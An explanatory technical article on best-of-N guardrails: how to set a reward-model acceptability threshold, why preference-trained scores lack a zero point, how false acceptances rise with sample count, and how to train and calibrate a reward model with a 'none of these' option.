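# Best-of-N guardrails: using a reward model's acceptability threshold to stop unacceptable responses, and what it costs

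## What a best-of-N guardrail is

A best-of-N guardrail is a check on a language model's output. For each prompt, the system generates several responses, scores each with a second model, and shows the user the highest-scoring one only if its score clears a minimum. If none does, the system withholds them all and does something else, such as passing the conversation to a person. The guardrail takes extra computation, since most of the responses go unused. It also leaves some prompts unanswered that an ordinary chatbot would have answered, sometimes well.

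A best-of-N guardrail builds on best-of-N sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) calls a widely used way to spend more computation on a response at the moment of use. The system draws N responses to one prompt independently, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. A reward model is a model trained to give a response to a prompt a score that stands in for human judgement. Plain best-of-N always returns a response, even if it is only what *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) calls "the least bad of many unacceptable options". That paper's remedy is an acceptability threshold, a score that a response must exceed before the system may show it to anyone.

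### One prompt, four responses

In an invented example, a customer writes to a software company's support chatbot: "You billed me twice for March. Can I have the second payment back?" The company refunds duplicate charges within 60 days, through a form on its website. The chatbot generates four responses, and the reward model scores them on a scale where zero separates acceptable from unacceptable responses.

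| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| An apology, with advice to wait for the next statement | −0.4 |
| A promise of the refund plus a $50 credit that the company does not offer | −1.1 |
| A flat statement that the company never refunds payments | −1.6 |
| A request to type the full card number into the chat | −2.3 |

Plain best-of-4 returns the apology, which breaks no rule but doesn't help the customer. A guardrail with its threshold at zero withholds all four responses. The customer then gets the operator's chosen fallback, which could be a refusal, a stock reply, or a human agent. Rho and Lee suggest that a chatbot should escalate to a person in a similar case, when the only reply it can offer complies with policy but is unhelpful.

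Sampling is random, so four fresh responses to the same question may be better. Suppose one of them explains the 60-day rule, links to the form and scores 1.2, while the other three score below zero. Both the guardrail and plain best-of-4 would return the good one. Given the same four responses and scores, the two methods differ only when the top score does not pass the threshold.

The guardrail relies on the reward model's scores, which are sometimes wrong. If the model wrongly treats the promise of a $50 credit as good service and scores it 0.8, the guardrail may deliver it. An unacceptable response that clears the threshold and reaches the user is called a false acceptance. The guardrail can also withhold an acceptable response, which is called a false rejection. This happens if the model scores a correct explanation of the refund form at −0.1 because it is curt, and no other response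 in the draw scores higher.

The apology at −0.4 is neither. Plain best-of-N returns it even though it never cleared a threshold, so counting only false acceptances understates how often plain best-of-N returns an unacceptable response.

The delivery rate is the share of prompts for which the guardrail returns a response. If it answers 800 prompts out of 1,000, the rate is 80%. A fall in false acceptances means little without the delivery rate, because a guardrail can eliminate false acceptances by withholding every response. Rho and Lee's main result, 70% fewer false acceptances in a small synthetic test, came with a large rise in false rejections.

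### Why ordinary scores have no pass mark

The example assumed a scale with a meaningful zero. Most reward models lack one because they are trained on comparisons between responses. Developers collect comparisons because people are poor at giving absolute scores. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but can often say with confidence which of two responses is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked between four and nine responses at a time. The developers then broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 pairs.

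To turn pairs into scores, developers most commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the chance that a labeller prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices probable, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

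In the table, the apology scores −0.4 and the false statement about refunds −1.6. The difference is 1.2, so the model predicts that a labeller would prefer the apology 77% of the time. Adding 10 to all four scores makes them 9.6, 8.9, 8.4 and 7.7, but doesn't change the difference between any two of them. The predictions and the training loss therefore stay the same, and no amount of further comparison data could be used to distinguish the two sets of scores. But with the threshold at zero, the guardrail now approves all four responses, including the request for the card number.

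The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, which makes it even harder to find a good cut-off by trial. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) writes the shift as C(x), an arbitrary function of the prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models directly from comparisons, includes a lemma that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt. A reward model could therefore score billing questions 10 points too high and password questions 3 points too low and still predict every comparison perfectly. A threshold tuned on billing questions would then be useless for password questions.

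Developers do set a zero point for reward model scores, but for purposes other than marking acceptability. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero, before using the scores in reinforcement learning. Applying the same shift to every prompt leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. The average human-written answer also doesn't mark the border of acceptability, since many below-average answers are usable.

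Two other repairs work better. Jacobson and colleagues replace each raw score with a percentile, the chance that a fresh response from the same language model to the same prompt would score lower. Their aim is to decide when more sampling is worth the wait, and percentiles suit it because they are comparable across prompts. Percentiles do not help a guardrail much, because on a prompt that the model always answers badly, its least bad answer still has a high percentile. Wang and colleagues instead call a response good if it beats a chosen reference response. For harmlessness, the reference can be a canned refusal, which gives a real acceptability threshold. A refusal is no use as a standard for helpfulness, so they used the 85th percentile of 64 responses sampled from the model, which again makes the standard relative to what the model produces.

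The gap comes from comparison data, not from reward models in general. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained on single responses, each labelled good or not good, learns the log-odds that a response is good, so a score of zero means an even chance. Reward models that check whether a mathematical answer or a program is correct also give scores that are comparable across prompts. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that existing preference datasets concentrate on pairs and often lack labels for whether a given response is good. Rho and Lee supply this information by letting labellers choose "none of these". For an existing Bradley-Terry model, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) prescribes adding a calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities before they are used for safety gating.

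### Where best-of-N came from

*ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) traces best-of-N as an alignment method to WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes drawing 4, 16 or 64 answers to a question and keeping the one that a reward model ranked highest. Human judges preferred the best of 64 to the same model's unselected answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Best-of-64 is the simpler method, but it takes much more computation per answer.

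The name and the procedure slightly predate WebGPT. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes "best-of-N (BoN)" policies that choose among as many as 512 summaries of a Reddit post. Like WebGPT, these policies returned the top-scoring candidate whatever its score. *LaMDA* (2022) describes a closer precursor of the guardrail, a Google dialogue model that first discarded candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest for quality, with sensibleness counting three times as much as specificity or interestingness.

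### Resampling and blocking

The more familiar kind of guardrail is a classifier that blocks. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, for example, flag risks in a language model's inputs and outputs. If there is only one response and the classifier can only block, the operator must either deliver that response or leave the prompt unanswered. A system that can resample can check other responses before leaving the prompt unanswered.

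The benefit of drawing more responses depends on how often the model produces an acceptable one. Suppose 30% of the chatbot's responses to the billing question are acceptable and the check makes no mistakes. Blocking alone then delivers an answer 30% of the time. With four independent draws, the chance that at least one is acceptable is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and with sixteen it is over 99%. The gain is much smaller on a hard prompt, one to which the model rarely produces an acceptable response. If only 1% of responses are acceptable, sixteen draws include an acceptable one about 15% of the time, so the user usually still gets the fallback.

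Real checks make mistakes, and resampling gives them more chances to do so. Suppose 2% of all responses are unacceptable but pass the check. A classifier used to pass or block a single response will let such a response through 2% of the time. Sixteen draws include at least one about 28% of the time, and the user will see it if it also has the highest score.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, describe a typical arrangement that combines the two approaches. The system samples several candidates, rejects those a safety model deems unsafe, and ranks the rest with a separate reward model. In the version they analyse, the system abstains if it rejects every candidate. Rho and Lee use a single score to both reject and rank responses. This is simpler, but when their reward model overrates a response, the same error helps it both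 pass the threshold and rank first.

### What counts as unacceptable

The four bad responses in the table are bad in different ways. Asking for a card number in a chat is harmful, the claim about refunds is false, the $50 credit is against company policy, and the apology is merely unhelpful. The operator decides which of these a guardrail should stop, and the error rates above are undefined until that decision is in a form that labellers can apply.

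Broad definitions are hard for labellers to apply. The InstructGPT team at first asked labellers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because answering it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. The team replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, including whether the output contained sexual or violent content, whether it denigrated a protected class, and whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Labellers also recorded whether the output made things up or failed to follow the instruction.

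If the definition of an acceptable reply is narrow, an empty reply can satisfy it. The LaMDA developers cite a bot that scores 70% on sensibleness by answering every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". They measured helpfulness separately, along with safety, factual grounding and whether a reply fits the role the application gives the model. In some settings, though, declining to answer is the right response. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes a legal question-answering system whose developers prefer an attempted answer when the supplied documents contain one and an abstention when they do not. An operator who marks every refusal as unhelpful would wrongly penalize the system for abstaining when the documents contain no answer.

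The definition also needs a rule for when raters disagree. After screening and training, InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. LaMDA's developers counted a response as safe if at least two of three crowdworkers found no violation of each safety objective, and as sensible if at least three of five said it was. Under a stricter voting rule, some of the responses that passed would have counted as unacceptable.

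Whether a guardrail should withhold the billing apology depends on the definition of "unacceptable". If the definition covers only harm, falsehood and policy breaches, the apology is acceptable and withholding it is a false rejection. If the definition also covers unhelpfulness, the guardrail should withhold it.

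## Check how often plain best-of-N delivers unacceptable responses

Before building a guardrail, an operator should measure how often plain best-of-N delivers an unacceptable response to the prompts users send. That rate depends largely on p, the chance that a single model response to a given prompt is acceptable. The value of p varies by prompt and is close to zero for hard ones.

### Why more samples can mean more false acceptances

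Rho and Lee analyse a single hard prompt. The model draws N independent responses, of which K are acceptable. K follows a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Let a(k, N) be the probability of a false acceptance (here, an unacceptable winner that scores above zero) when k of the N responses are acceptable. Averaging over the possible values of k gives the overall probability:

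FA(N) = Σ P(K = k) · a(k, N), summed from k = 0 to k = N

Suppose the model draws one more response. With probability 1 − p it is unacceptable, and the risk of a false acceptance stays the same or rises. The new response may take first place with a score above zero, but it can't undo an existing false acceptance, because it would need an even higher score to displace the winner. With probability p the new response is acceptable and may outscore a bad winner. On a hard prompt p is tiny, so almost every extra draw adds another bad response that the reward model may overrate.

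Rho and Lee conclude that on hard prompts the probability of a false acceptance rises with N. They limit the claim to values of N that are not too large, but do not work out where the rise ends, which depends on p and on how the reward model ranks good responses against bad ones.

### Worked cases

Suppose the reward model mistakenly scores 1% of unacceptable responses above zero, and these errors are independent. If the language model produces only unacceptable responses, a false acceptance occurs whenever at least one of the N responses scores above zero. The probability of a false acceptance is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for one response, 27.5% for 32, and approaches 100% as N grows.

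In the second case, p is 5% and acceptable responses always outscore unacceptable ones. A false acceptance now happens only when all N responses are unacceptable and at least one scores above zero, so its probability is 0.95^N × (1 − 0.99^N). This is about 1% at N = 1, peaks near 6.6% around N = 18, and falls to 1.8% at N = 64, where the N responses nearly always include an acceptable one and best-of-N selects it.

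This fall depends on the acceptable response being chosen over any unacceptable ones that pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a formula for systems that choose at random among the candidates that pass a check. Suppose p is again 5%, and the check passes every acceptable response and 1% of unacceptable ones. Then 5% of all responses are acceptable and pass, while 0.95% are unacceptable and pass, so 16% of the passing responses are unacceptable. As N grows, the probability of a false acceptance rises towards 16% and never falls.

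| N | p = 0 | p = 5%, acceptable responses always outscore bad ones | p = 5%, random choice among responses that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.95% | 0.95% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| 18 | 16.5% | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 5.3% | 13.7% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 1.8% | 15.7% |

A reward model that scores some bad responses above good ones could do worse than random choice. Even with perfect ranking, the peak varies widely with p. At p = 1%, the probability peaks at 25% when N = 69, so an operator who draws 16 or 32 responses sees only the rise. At p = 30%, it never gets much above 1%.

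### Better averages and more failures

In Rho and Lee's synthetic test, false acceptances rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, even though the average true quality of the selected responses improved. This can happen when most of the improvement comes from easier prompts and most of the extra false acceptances come from hard ones.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 prompts have p = 30% and the other 100 have p = 0, with the same 1% error rate and perfect ranking as before. With one response per prompt, about 270 users get an acceptable response. With 32, about 900 do, but false acceptances rise from about 7 to about 28, and nearly all of those 28 are on the 100 prompts with p = 0. A dashboard that showed only average quality would show a large improvement without revealing the rise in false acceptances.

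In this example, the total number of unacceptable responses falls from 730 to 100. A guardrail with its threshold at zero would withhold the 72 of those 100 that score below zero and deliver the other 28. With Rho and Lee's reward model at N = 32, a zero threshold would have withheld fewer than half of the unacceptable winners, because 177 scored below zero and 210 were false acceptances.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found a related effect on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write 200 solutions to each problem, then simulated a system that keeps trying until a solution passes a limited set of tests, averaging the results over 1,000 random orderings of the solutions. The share of false positives, solutions that passed these tests but failed a fuller set, grew with the number of attempts, steeply for some models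 and gradually for others. The models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went to the hard ones, where a pass was more likely to be false.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. The study sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker passed an answer. Human experts judged 28% of the passed answers false where two attempts were enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight.

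### Collect the responses and label them

The diagnostic starts with a random sample of prompts from real traffic, since a benchmark may contain far fewer or far more hard prompts. For each prompt, the operator draws M responses with the same model and settings as in deployment, where M is at least the largest N under consideration. Iyengar typically uses between 8 and 64 responses per task for a similar purpose. A small pool gives only a rough estimate of p for hard prompts. At 95% confidence, p could still be as high as 31% if none of 8 responses is acceptable, but only about 5% if none of 64 is.

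Judges then label the responses as acceptable or not, without seeing the scores. The reward model cannot replace the judges, because selection favours the responses that it overrates. Shah and Li (2026) point out in *Holdout Best-of-N* that with a noisy scorer, the top score can rise with N even if all the candidates are equally good. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 school mathematics problems and selected winners with a public reward model. The winners' average score kept rising with N, while their accuracy peaked and then fell.

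Using a second AI model instead of people to check the selected responses is risky, especially if it resembles the model that selected them. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), one vision-language model picked the best of 16 generated images and another judged the winner. The judge passed 34.7% of the winners that people called wrong, but only 18.8% of the wrong images from a generator that had further training and made one image per prompt, with no selection. In Rao and colleagues' hardest group, experts found 49% of passed answers false, while two language-model judges marked only 24% and 13% false.

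Polling more judges may not help either. Iyengar reports that at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark. An operator who can't afford human labels for everything should at least have people check a random sample of the winners.

### Estimate p and plot the curves

The operator estimates p for each prompt as the share of its M responses that the judges accept. The operator should look at the distribution of p across prompts, because the average doesn't show how many prompts are hard. In Iyengar's data, one small open model solved a mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem had p = 27%, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

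Rho and Lee draw 150 responses to each prompt and call the prompt hard if at most one scores above zero. A count that low would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if each response had a 5% chance of scoring above zero. The test can miss hard prompts because it relies on the reward model's scores. If the model wrongly scores 1% of bad responses above zero, a prompt with no acceptable responses will still have two or more above zero 44% of the time, and the test will not identify it as hard. Counting the responses that humans label acceptable avoids this problem.

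Next comes the plot of failures against N. There is no need to run best-of-N separately for each N, because one pool of responses serves for all of them. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the method, which came out of the WebGPT work. Rank the M responses from the lowest score (1) to the highest (M). In a random subset of size N, the response with rank i wins with probability

C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

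since the other N − 1 members must all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The formula assumes that no two scores are equal. Adding up these probabilities over the responses that are unacceptable and score above zero gives the false acceptance rate for that prompt.

Suppose that in a pool of eight responses, the top-ranked one is acceptable, the second is unacceptable but has a positive score, and the other six score below zero. The false acceptance rate is 12.5% at N = 1, 29% at N = 4 and zero at N = 8. This is a small version of the rise and fall in the second worked case.

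Averaging over prompts produces the false acceptance curve. Two more curves from the same labels help to explain it:

- **All unacceptable winners.** This adds up the same probabilities over every unacceptable response, whatever its score. It needs only a ranking, so an operator whose reward model has no meaningful zero can still plot it.
- **No acceptable response in the draw.** If g of the M responses are acceptable, the probability is C(M − g, N) / C(M, N). No reward model could have found a good answer in these draws.

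An error rate measured on single responses can't reliably replace the curves, because it may understate the error rate among best-of-n winners. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, set thresholds on single answers to mathematics problems and then applied them to best-of-n winners. With one model, using a score read from its internal activations, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 times the target at n = 1 to 1.52 times at n = 32. The same type of score showed no rise on a second model, so an operator can't know in advance whether the error rate will rise.

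Fully labelling 200 prompts with 64 responses each takes 12,800 labels. Schweisthal and colleagues offer an estimate that needs fewer, using logged traffic with one labelled response per prompt and a pool of unlabelled ones. They use the pool to rank the labelled response. If it outscores a fraction F of fresh responses, it gets a weight of about N × F^(N−1), which is how much more often best-of-N would return it than a single draw would. The full method also uses a model's predictions of quality to reduce noise. At large N, the estimate becomes noisy because a few top-ranked responses carry most of the weight. One label per prompt is also too few to estimate p for each prompt.

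### What the results call for

If the curve for all unacceptable winners is close to zero at the N in use, plain best-of-N is enough. Rho and Lee similarly suggest that an ordinary ranking model may be enough when labellers rarely reject every response. However, 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of winners are unacceptable requires at least 230 prompts with no unacceptable winners, according to a formula in Balaji.

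The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even when computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

If many draws contain no acceptable response, the operator needs a better generator, because a guardrail would often return only the fallback. Rho and Lee recommend further fine-tuning on high-quality data when labellers often reject every response. Bhatnagar's results suggest that extra sampling is a poor replacement for such training on hard prompts. When prompts specified where one object should be relative to another, people found a correct image among eight from the base model for 52% of prompts, while a single image from a version with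 further training was correct for 92%. On the remaining prompts, about three images from the base model were as good as one from the trained version.

Sometimes a draw contains acceptable responses, but the reward model scores an unacceptable one highest. The curve for all unacceptable winners then lies well above the curve for draws with no acceptable response, and the reward model needs improvement. Over all of Bhatnagar's prompts, automatic judges found at least one correct image among 16 from the base model 75.6% of the time, but the picker chose a correct one only 58.8% of the time.

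A guardrail is most useful when the model answers most prompts well and a minority of hard prompts produce most of the unacceptable responses that best-of-N selects. The reward model must also score most of those responses below zero, where a threshold can catch them.

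## Train a reward model that can reject every response

Comparisons between responses can't give the reward a meaningful zero, so Rho and Lee change the labelling task. Labellers see a prompt with one or more responses and choose either the best response or "none of these", which economists call an outside option.

### Collect the labels

The training responses should come from the language model that the guardrail will check, because its mistakes are the ones the reward model has to recognise. Plausible mistakes are the hardest to recognise. *ZeroPoint* (Marín, 2026) trained a small model to route a request to one option on a list, or to none. When the right queue for a support ticket was missing and the other queues were close to it in meaning, the model picked a wrong queue with at least 90% confidence in 18.7% of cases. It never did so with film reviews and newsgroup posts, which belonged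 in no queue.

The instructions for choosing "none" determine how good a response must be to score above zero. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a set of human preference labels, were told to choose "neither response is valid" only for egregious problems. If both responses could be better but followed the prompt without a critical error, they had to pick one. A reward model trained on such labels would score a mediocre answer as acceptable, so an operator who wants a stricter guardrail needs stricter instructions for annotators.

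Labellers also need a separate way to record that they can't decide. *DPO Unchained* (2025), a paper on the theory of preference training, distinguishes between declining to choose because two responses are hard to compare and rejecting both because they are too poor. If the labelling form has one button for both cases, the reward model will learn to give low scores to good responses that were hard to compare.

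### From choices to scores

To turn the choices into scores, Rho and Lee use a discrete-choice model from the economist Daniel McFadden. Each option i has a utility for the labeller, made up of a fixed score and random noise:

U_i = S_i + ε_i

The labeller picks the option with the highest utility. The noise stands for whatever makes labellers differ from one another or from their own earlier choices. The model assumes that each noise term is an independent draw from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that leads to simple formulas. Only differences between utilities matter, so the score of "none", S_0, can be subtracted from every score. This gives R_i = S_i − S_0 for each response and zero for "none". The choice probabilities are then

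P(response i) = exp(R_i) / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

P(none) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(R_j))

where both sums run over all the responses shown.

Suppose a labeller sees two responses with scores of 0.5 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 1.65 and 0.37, and "none" contributes 1, for a total of 3.02. The labeller therefore chooses the first response 55% of the time, the second 12%, and neither 33%.

Dividing the first formula by the second shows that R_i is the logarithm of P(response i) / P(none), or the log-odds of choosing response i over "none". In the example, the odds of choosing the first response over "none" are 1.65 to 1, and the logarithm of 1.65 is 0.5.

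If the labeller sees only one response, the chance of acceptance is σ(R), which is 62% for a score of 0.5 and 27% for a score of −1. At a score of zero the chance is 50%, so almost half of labellers would reject a response that barely clears a zero threshold. An operator who wants nine in ten labellers to accept a response needs a threshold of about 2.2, the natural logarithm of 9, before any adjustment for the number of candidates.

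### Why zero now has a meaning

Training maximises the probability of the labellers' choices. For one labelled prompt, the log-likelihood is

log P(choice) = R(chosen) − log(1 + Σ exp(R_j))

where R(chosen) is zero if the labeller chose "none". When a labeller picks a response, training raises its score and lowers the others. When a labeller picks "none", training lowers all of them, each in proportion to the probability that the model had given it. In the example, a "none" label pushes the first score down more than four times as hard as the second.

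Adding 10 to both scores would make no difference to a Bradley-Terry model, but here it would cut the predicted chance of "none" from 33% to about 0.002%. Any "none" label in the data would then sharply raise the training loss. Among labellers who pick one of the two responses, the model still predicts that 82% pick the first, as Bradley-Terry does for a score difference of 1.5.

The quality a response needs to score zero varies by prompt. Rho and Lee write S_0 as C(x), a rejection threshold that depends on the prompt x, because labellers tolerate small errors in responses to creative requests that they would not tolerate in factual answers. The reward model learns R directly, without estimating C(x) separately. Responses to different prompts that get the same score are therefore equally likely to be accepted, but they may differ in quality.

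The formula may matter less than the "none" labels. Marín compared several ways of letting the routing model abstain, using the same text encoder for each. One version fixed the score of "none" at zero, and another learned that score from the request. Marín trained both on lists that sometimes lacked a right option, and both made the right decision in about 70% of cases. A third version, trained only on lists with a right option, abstained when its top probability was low. It was right in 61% of cases. When no option fitted, it confidently chose one 29% of the time, compared with 4% to 5% for the other two.

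The fixed zero had a clearer advantage in an earlier prototype. For ticket queues that were always listed during training, the learned score did no better than chance at detecting whether the right queue was listed. Routing is easier to define than judging free text, so these results are only indirect evidence about reward models.

### Near-duplicate responses distort the zero point

The choice model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If people are evenly split between dogs and cats, the model gives "dog" a probability of one half. Adding "feline" as a third option cuts this to one third, even though people like dogs as much as before.

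Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on answers to a single question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-4 simulated the labellers, and chose an answer written by GPT-4 over one written by GPT-3.5 about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted about 70% of choices correctly when each query had one answer of each kind, but its accuracy fell below 50% when each query had one GPT-3.5 answer and three similar GPT-4 answers. The three GPT-4 answers split the choices between them, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer was chosen 30% of the time.

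Vote splitting also lowers scores relative to "none". Suppose a response has a true score of 0.5, so 62% of labellers would accept it. If labellers are shown two near-copies of it, the same 62% split evenly between them, so each copy gets 31% of the choices and "none" gets 38%. Each copy's fitted score is then log(31/38), or about −0.2, so the guardrail would reject a response that most labellers find acceptable. In general, J copies lower the score by log J, which is about 0.7 for two copies and 1.4 for four.

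Rho and Lee consider the assumption tolerable in their setting, but recommend a richer noise model when the alternatives are correlated. Responses from one model to the same prompt will often be correlated. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a developer can pool the data for exact copies, but that language models rarely repeat a response word for word. More often, two responses differ by a synonym or a small change in grammar.

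Developers can reduce vote splitting between similar responses by removing near-duplicates before labelling and showing few responses at a time. If only one response is shown, no other can take votes from it, and the choice model becomes ordinary logistic regression on accept-or-reject labels. The likelihood allows the number of responses to vary, so developers can mix single responses, which locate the zero point, with pairs, which give more information about ranking.

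### Keep the "none" labels in proportion

When one label is much more common than the others, developers often discard some of its examples to balance the data. With an outside option, this moves the zero point. Rho and Lee take the argument from Manski and Lerman (1977), in *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, a paper on samples selected according to what people chose. Let Q be an option's share of the original labels and H its share after resampling. The fitted score R′ is then

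R′ = R + log(H_i / Q_i) − log(H_0 / Q_0)

where the subscript 0 stands for "none". Suppose labellers see two responses per prompt and choose each 20% of the time and "none" 60% of the time. A developer discards two thirds of the "none" labels, so that all three shares become one third. Every score rises by 0.51 + 0.59 = 1.10. A response with a true score of −1, which only 27% of labellers would accept, now scores 0.10 and clears a zero threshold.

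The ranking of the responses doesn't change, so a test of pairwise accuracy won't reveal the mistake. A developer whose model rarely fails may be tempted to copy extra "none" labels into the data, but this causes the opposite error and makes the guardrail too strict. *An efficient method of moments estimator for discrete choice models* notes that researchers often sample by choice because one choice is rare.

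Rho and Lee tell developers never to rebalance, but that is stricter than necessary if the developer knows the original shares. *An introduction to estimation with choice-based sample data* (Hosek, 1979) explains how weights can restore consistent estimates. *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, part of the documentation for the R package choicer, gives Manski and Lerman's weight as Q/H, the chosen option's original share divided by its share in the rebalanced data. In the example, each remaining "none" label gets a weight of 1.8 and each other label gets 0.6.

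Alternatively, the developer can train without weights and subtract 1.10 from every score afterwards. The statistics software company SAS describes both weighting and such an offset for ordinary logistic regression, where uncorrected sampling distorts predicted probabilities and false positive rates. Either correction is valid only if the developer discarded "none" labels at the same rate for all prompts. If the rate differed by topic, each topic needs its own correction.

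When the original share is known only roughly, Zelig, another R package, lets the user enter a range, such as 5% to 10%. For a guardrail, that range would leave the zero point uncertain by about 0.75, enough to move a response's chance of acceptance from 50% to 68%.

A developer who needs more "none" labels can label more prompts on topics that the language model handles poorly. This doesn't shift the zero point, because it selects prompts by topic, regardless of what the labellers choose.

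The share of "none" labels can help show whether the operator needs a better generator or only an ordinary ranking model, but it depends on how many responses labellers see. If 30% of a model's responses to each prompt are acceptable, labellers will reject all of them 49% of the time when they see two and 24% of the time when they see four. A low share also leaves the zero point poorly measured. If labellers choose "none" for 1% of 10,000 prompts spread over 50 topics, each topic has only about two "none" labels.

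### Other ways to get a zero point

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate responses on a five-point scale and compare them in pairs, then trained reward models on each kind of data. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two responses higher, the best model trained only on ratings got 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons got 92.7. Learning an absolute scale therefore didn't reduce ranking accuracy. The rating model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4 and had the same meanings as the annotators' ratings. A 3 still meant "mostly helpful", for example, so a developer could use it as a threshold. RewardBench doesn't test how well such a threshold works.

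Ratings are coarser than comparisons. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Training the rating model further on comparisons raised its RewardBench score to 93.7, and a final adjustment of its weights raised it to 94.1. But the final model's scores on the benchmark ran from −33.5 to 2.7, so they no longer fit the 0-to-4 rating scale. A developer could keep two scores, one for ranking responses and one for the threshold.

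**Pass-or-fail labels** are equivalent to a choice between a single response and an outside option. They suit an operator who already has a good ranking model and only needs to check that the responses it ranks highest are acceptable.

Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could choose **"Neither response is valid"** when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues excluded these annotations before training. This exclusion sets H_0 to zero in the bias formula and makes the shift infinite, so the remaining comparisons contain no information about the zero point. No model was trained on the label, so the dataset provides no evidence of how much it would have helped.

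**Ties.** Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of Bradley-Terry in which labellers can call two responses equal:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ exp(r(B)))

The parameter θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after the probabilities of the two preferences. With θ = 2 and equal scores, each response wins a third of the time and they tie a third of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that ignoring ties makes the learned differences between responses too small. Language models fine-tuned with the tie model also did better than those fine-tuned with plain Bradley-Terry, on data in which other language models had labelled the ties. But ties can't supply an acceptability threshold, because adding 10 to both scores still doesn't change these probabilities, so two excellent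 responses tie as readily as two terrible ones.

**A preference for abstention.** The September 2026 study *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* starts from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. In half of the test conditions, the researchers removed the passage that answers the question, so the preferred response was to abstain. Training raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small open model, from 59.3% to 84.9% on the legal pairs. On unanswerable questions in a separate general benchmark, the trained model preferred abstention 78% of the time, up from 30% before training.

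Response length was a large part of the difficulty. When the passage was missing, abstentions averaged 12 tokens and attempted answers averaged 104, so length was a clue to which response was right. Training on the original legal pairs improved accuracy by only 2.6 points, compared with 22.5 points for training on versions rewritten to have similar lengths.

The legal study began with a separate label for each response but converted the labels into pairs, which removed the zero point separating acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. An operator could restore one by scoring a stock abstention with the candidates and delivering only a response that scores higher. The abstention would resemble the canned refusal that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used as a reference for harmlessness. The legal study did not test such a guardrail, and its model still preferred the unsupported answer in 22%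 of the unanswerable cases.

### Check the scores against new labels

*From Approximation to Emergence* advises evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its effects in use. Calibration matters most for a guardrail. If the model is well calibrated, labellers will accept responses with a score of R at a rate close to σ(R).

Rho and Lee describe a check that reuses held-out choices. A response counts as acceptable if the labeller chose it, and every response shown counts as unacceptable if the labeller chose "none". The check excludes responses that lost to another response, because we can't tell from the choice whether they were good enough. In the earlier example, the first response would have 55 acceptances for every 33 rejections, an acceptance rate of 62%, which equals σ(0.5).

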